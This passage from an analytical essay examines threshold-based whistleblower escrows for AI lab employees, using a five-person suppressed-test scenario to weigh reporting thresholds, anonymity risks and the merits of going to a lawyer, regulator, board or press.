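Ayres and Unkovic doubted that laws against retaliation were enough to reassure whistleblowers. They describe how the Los Angeles police used to transfer officers who reported misconduct to stations far from home, a practice called "freeway therapy". One officer said he lost his post in the dog unit and gained a four-hour commute after defending a colleague, and a jury awarded him $3.6 million. Ayres and Unkovic did not expect an escrow to end unofficial retaliation, but thought it would make bad patterns easier to identify and prove.

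The False Claims Act offers whistleblowers up to 30% of the money recovered from someone who defrauded the government, but only the first person to bring the claim can collect. This seems to reward speed, but a lone claimant may lack proof and face a countersuit, so she might still prefer to wait for others. An employee whose report was held in escrow could lose the reward to a colleague who filed directly.

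AI labs can also punish employees through their equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44–57% of it in equity. To turn that equity into cash, employees of a private company often depend on share sales that the company controls. A lab could exclude three people from a sale almost as easily as one, so reporting as a group might not provide the safety that Cashman's model requires, though three plaintiffs would find it easier to prove retaliation. Reporting as a group does not reduce the danger for employees on work visas, who can lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs.

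### Five people and a suppressed test

Suppose five people know that a lab has suppressed a test result: the two engineers who ran the test, a biologist who checked it, their manager, and the executive who ordered its removal. Both engineers submit reports to an escrow that keeps them sealed until it has three. The manager and the executive would be reporting themselves, so the third report depends on the biologist, who does not know that two colleagues have already reported. With a threshold of two, the escrow would already have released the reports.

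The table below assumes that each of the five independently has a 40% chance of reporting. The last two columns assume that the reports leave out names, but the lab knows the threshold and learns of the release immediately.

| Reports needed | Chance that the finding comes out | Chance that a given one of the five reported | The same, if the lab clears the manager and executive |
|---|---|---|---|
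| 1 (direct report) | 92% | 20% | 33% |
| 2 | 66% | 40% | 67% |
| 3 | 32% | 60% | 100% |

With a threshold of three, each person would need a 59% chance of reporting, instead of 40% with a threshold of two, to give the finding a 66% chance of coming out. The higher threshold can also remove anonymity in a small group. If the executive knows that neither she nor the manager reported, a match of three identifies everyone else as a reporter. With 1,000 possible reporters, raising the threshold from two to three would increase the suspicion on each person only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

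A threshold of three could still be better for people who intend to go public under their own names. Cashman calculates that the threshold should equal the number of people who must stand by the report plus the number who might withdraw. If an engineer feels safe with one ally but fears that one of the group will recant under pressure, she needs three people. In this example, the third is again the biologist. But a threshold of two also prevents probing that detects a match without opening it, which Arun and colleagues found is possible only with higher thresholds.

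The lab can also use timing to guess who filed. Matched reports open when the last depositor files, so a call from a regulator the next day shows roughly when that person acted. Suppose one of the five employees resigned that week, and someone who is leaving is five times as likely to file as each of the other four. The chance that she made the last deposit rises from 20% to 56%. The escrow could hide the timing by waiting a random few weeks before releasing a match, but this would further delay the warning. The lab could also check who had recently opened the file, or give each of the five a slightly different copy and see which version surfaced. A lawyer could reduce the risk from marked copies by describing the document to a regulator instead of forwarding it.

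Even making the deposit can leave traces. Psst tells people not to use a work device or network, and lets them tag their concern with their department's name. The tags help Psst's lawyers find matches, but if a department has five members, anyone who obtained the tags would have only five suspects.

Trapp describes a way to check that depositors work at the lab without alerting the lab. The software writes a random grocery list, and the employee emails it from her work address to her personal one, which looks to her employer like a shopping reminder. The company's mail server automatically adds a digital signature, which proves that the message came from a company account. However, the signature doesn't prove that she saw the test.

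### Lawyer, regulator, board or press

A lawyer is the safest person for the employee to tell first. At Psst, lawyers compare the tags by hand, decrypt the deposits that seem to match, and contact each depositor separately. Neither learns who the other is unless both choose to work together. They can then take their account to a journalist, a member of Congress or a regulator, according to Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*. Depositors can also ask for a lawyer without waiting for a match, and Psst aims to arrange a meeting within five days. But the lawyer cannot make the lab release the test result, and she needs her client's permission to tell anyone who can make it do so.

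A regulator with subpoena powers could demand the result and question all five people, which would make the two engineers less conspicuous. It would need staff who understand AI, as Ganz and Koch recommend, and would need to act quickly. Boeing employees have had reason to doubt that officials will act quickly, since a federal investigation prompted by the whistleblower John Barnett took nearly four years.

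The lab's board could order publication of the result or delay the model's release the same day, and telling the board reveals no trade secrets to outsiders. But a director who asked the executive about the test would alert her that someone had talked. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Ganz and Koch want such channels to be independent of executives and company lawyers, and ideally under the board's control. A channel like that would help the engineers only if the directors had not approved the suppression themselves.

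Journalists already act as informal escrows. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources described to Mills a widening gap between the power of AI and people's ability to control it (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). A reporter can promise anonymity and wait for several accounts before publishing, but unlike an encrypted escrow, she can read the first one immediately and look for a second. Ayres and Unkovic suggested an "informant escrow" that would release allegations to a newspaper, so that each source would know there were others.

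Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who said in a survey that anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent concerns, though he or she would have preferred a more structured channel. Sources also have the least legal protection when they go to the press. Ganz and Koch advise against even asking American legislators to protect public disclosures, because such protection has no precedent. A news story about a pathogen test could also reveal something dangerous. In the case of the suppressed test, the engineers would do best to see a lawyer first, then go to a regulator, and turn to the press only if the regulator does nothing.

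### Who would have stayed silent

Some employees would probably give an escrow information they would give nobody else. Jennifer Gibson, co-founder of Psst, told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year and that 55 employees submitted concerns to a trial version of its safe. These numbers are evidence of demand, but they don't measure how many of the 55 found a match or would otherwise have kept quiet. Psst helped Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, find an employment lawyer, and with that lawyer he later sued WhatsApp's owner, Meta, over alleged security failures.

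Another employee in the survey did not know of any government channel and believed that using one would break a confidentiality agreement. Someone in that position may need an hour with a lawyer more than a second witness. If one of the two engineers would have gone straight to California's attorney general after such a conversation, that report would have been legally protected, but an escrow with a threshold of three keeps it sealed.

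Deposits also create a dated record. In a dispute like Kim's, this could show that an employee had raised the danger before she lost her job. To prove retaliation, she would normally also need to show that the company knew about her concern, which the deposit would not do. She could also get a dated record without a threshold, because Psst lets people save a date-stamped entry that nobody else reads.

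A suppressed test, unlike most harassment, usually leaves documents. If an engineer can point to the internal result and to a published safety report that omits it, a regulator can see the omission without a second witness. She may not have to copy the file, since its title and date would be enough for the regulator to demand it. Other witnesses matter more for establishing what an executive said when ordering the result removed, and whether the executive believed the result or thought the test was faulty. The engineer could report the document now and deposit only her account of that conversation.
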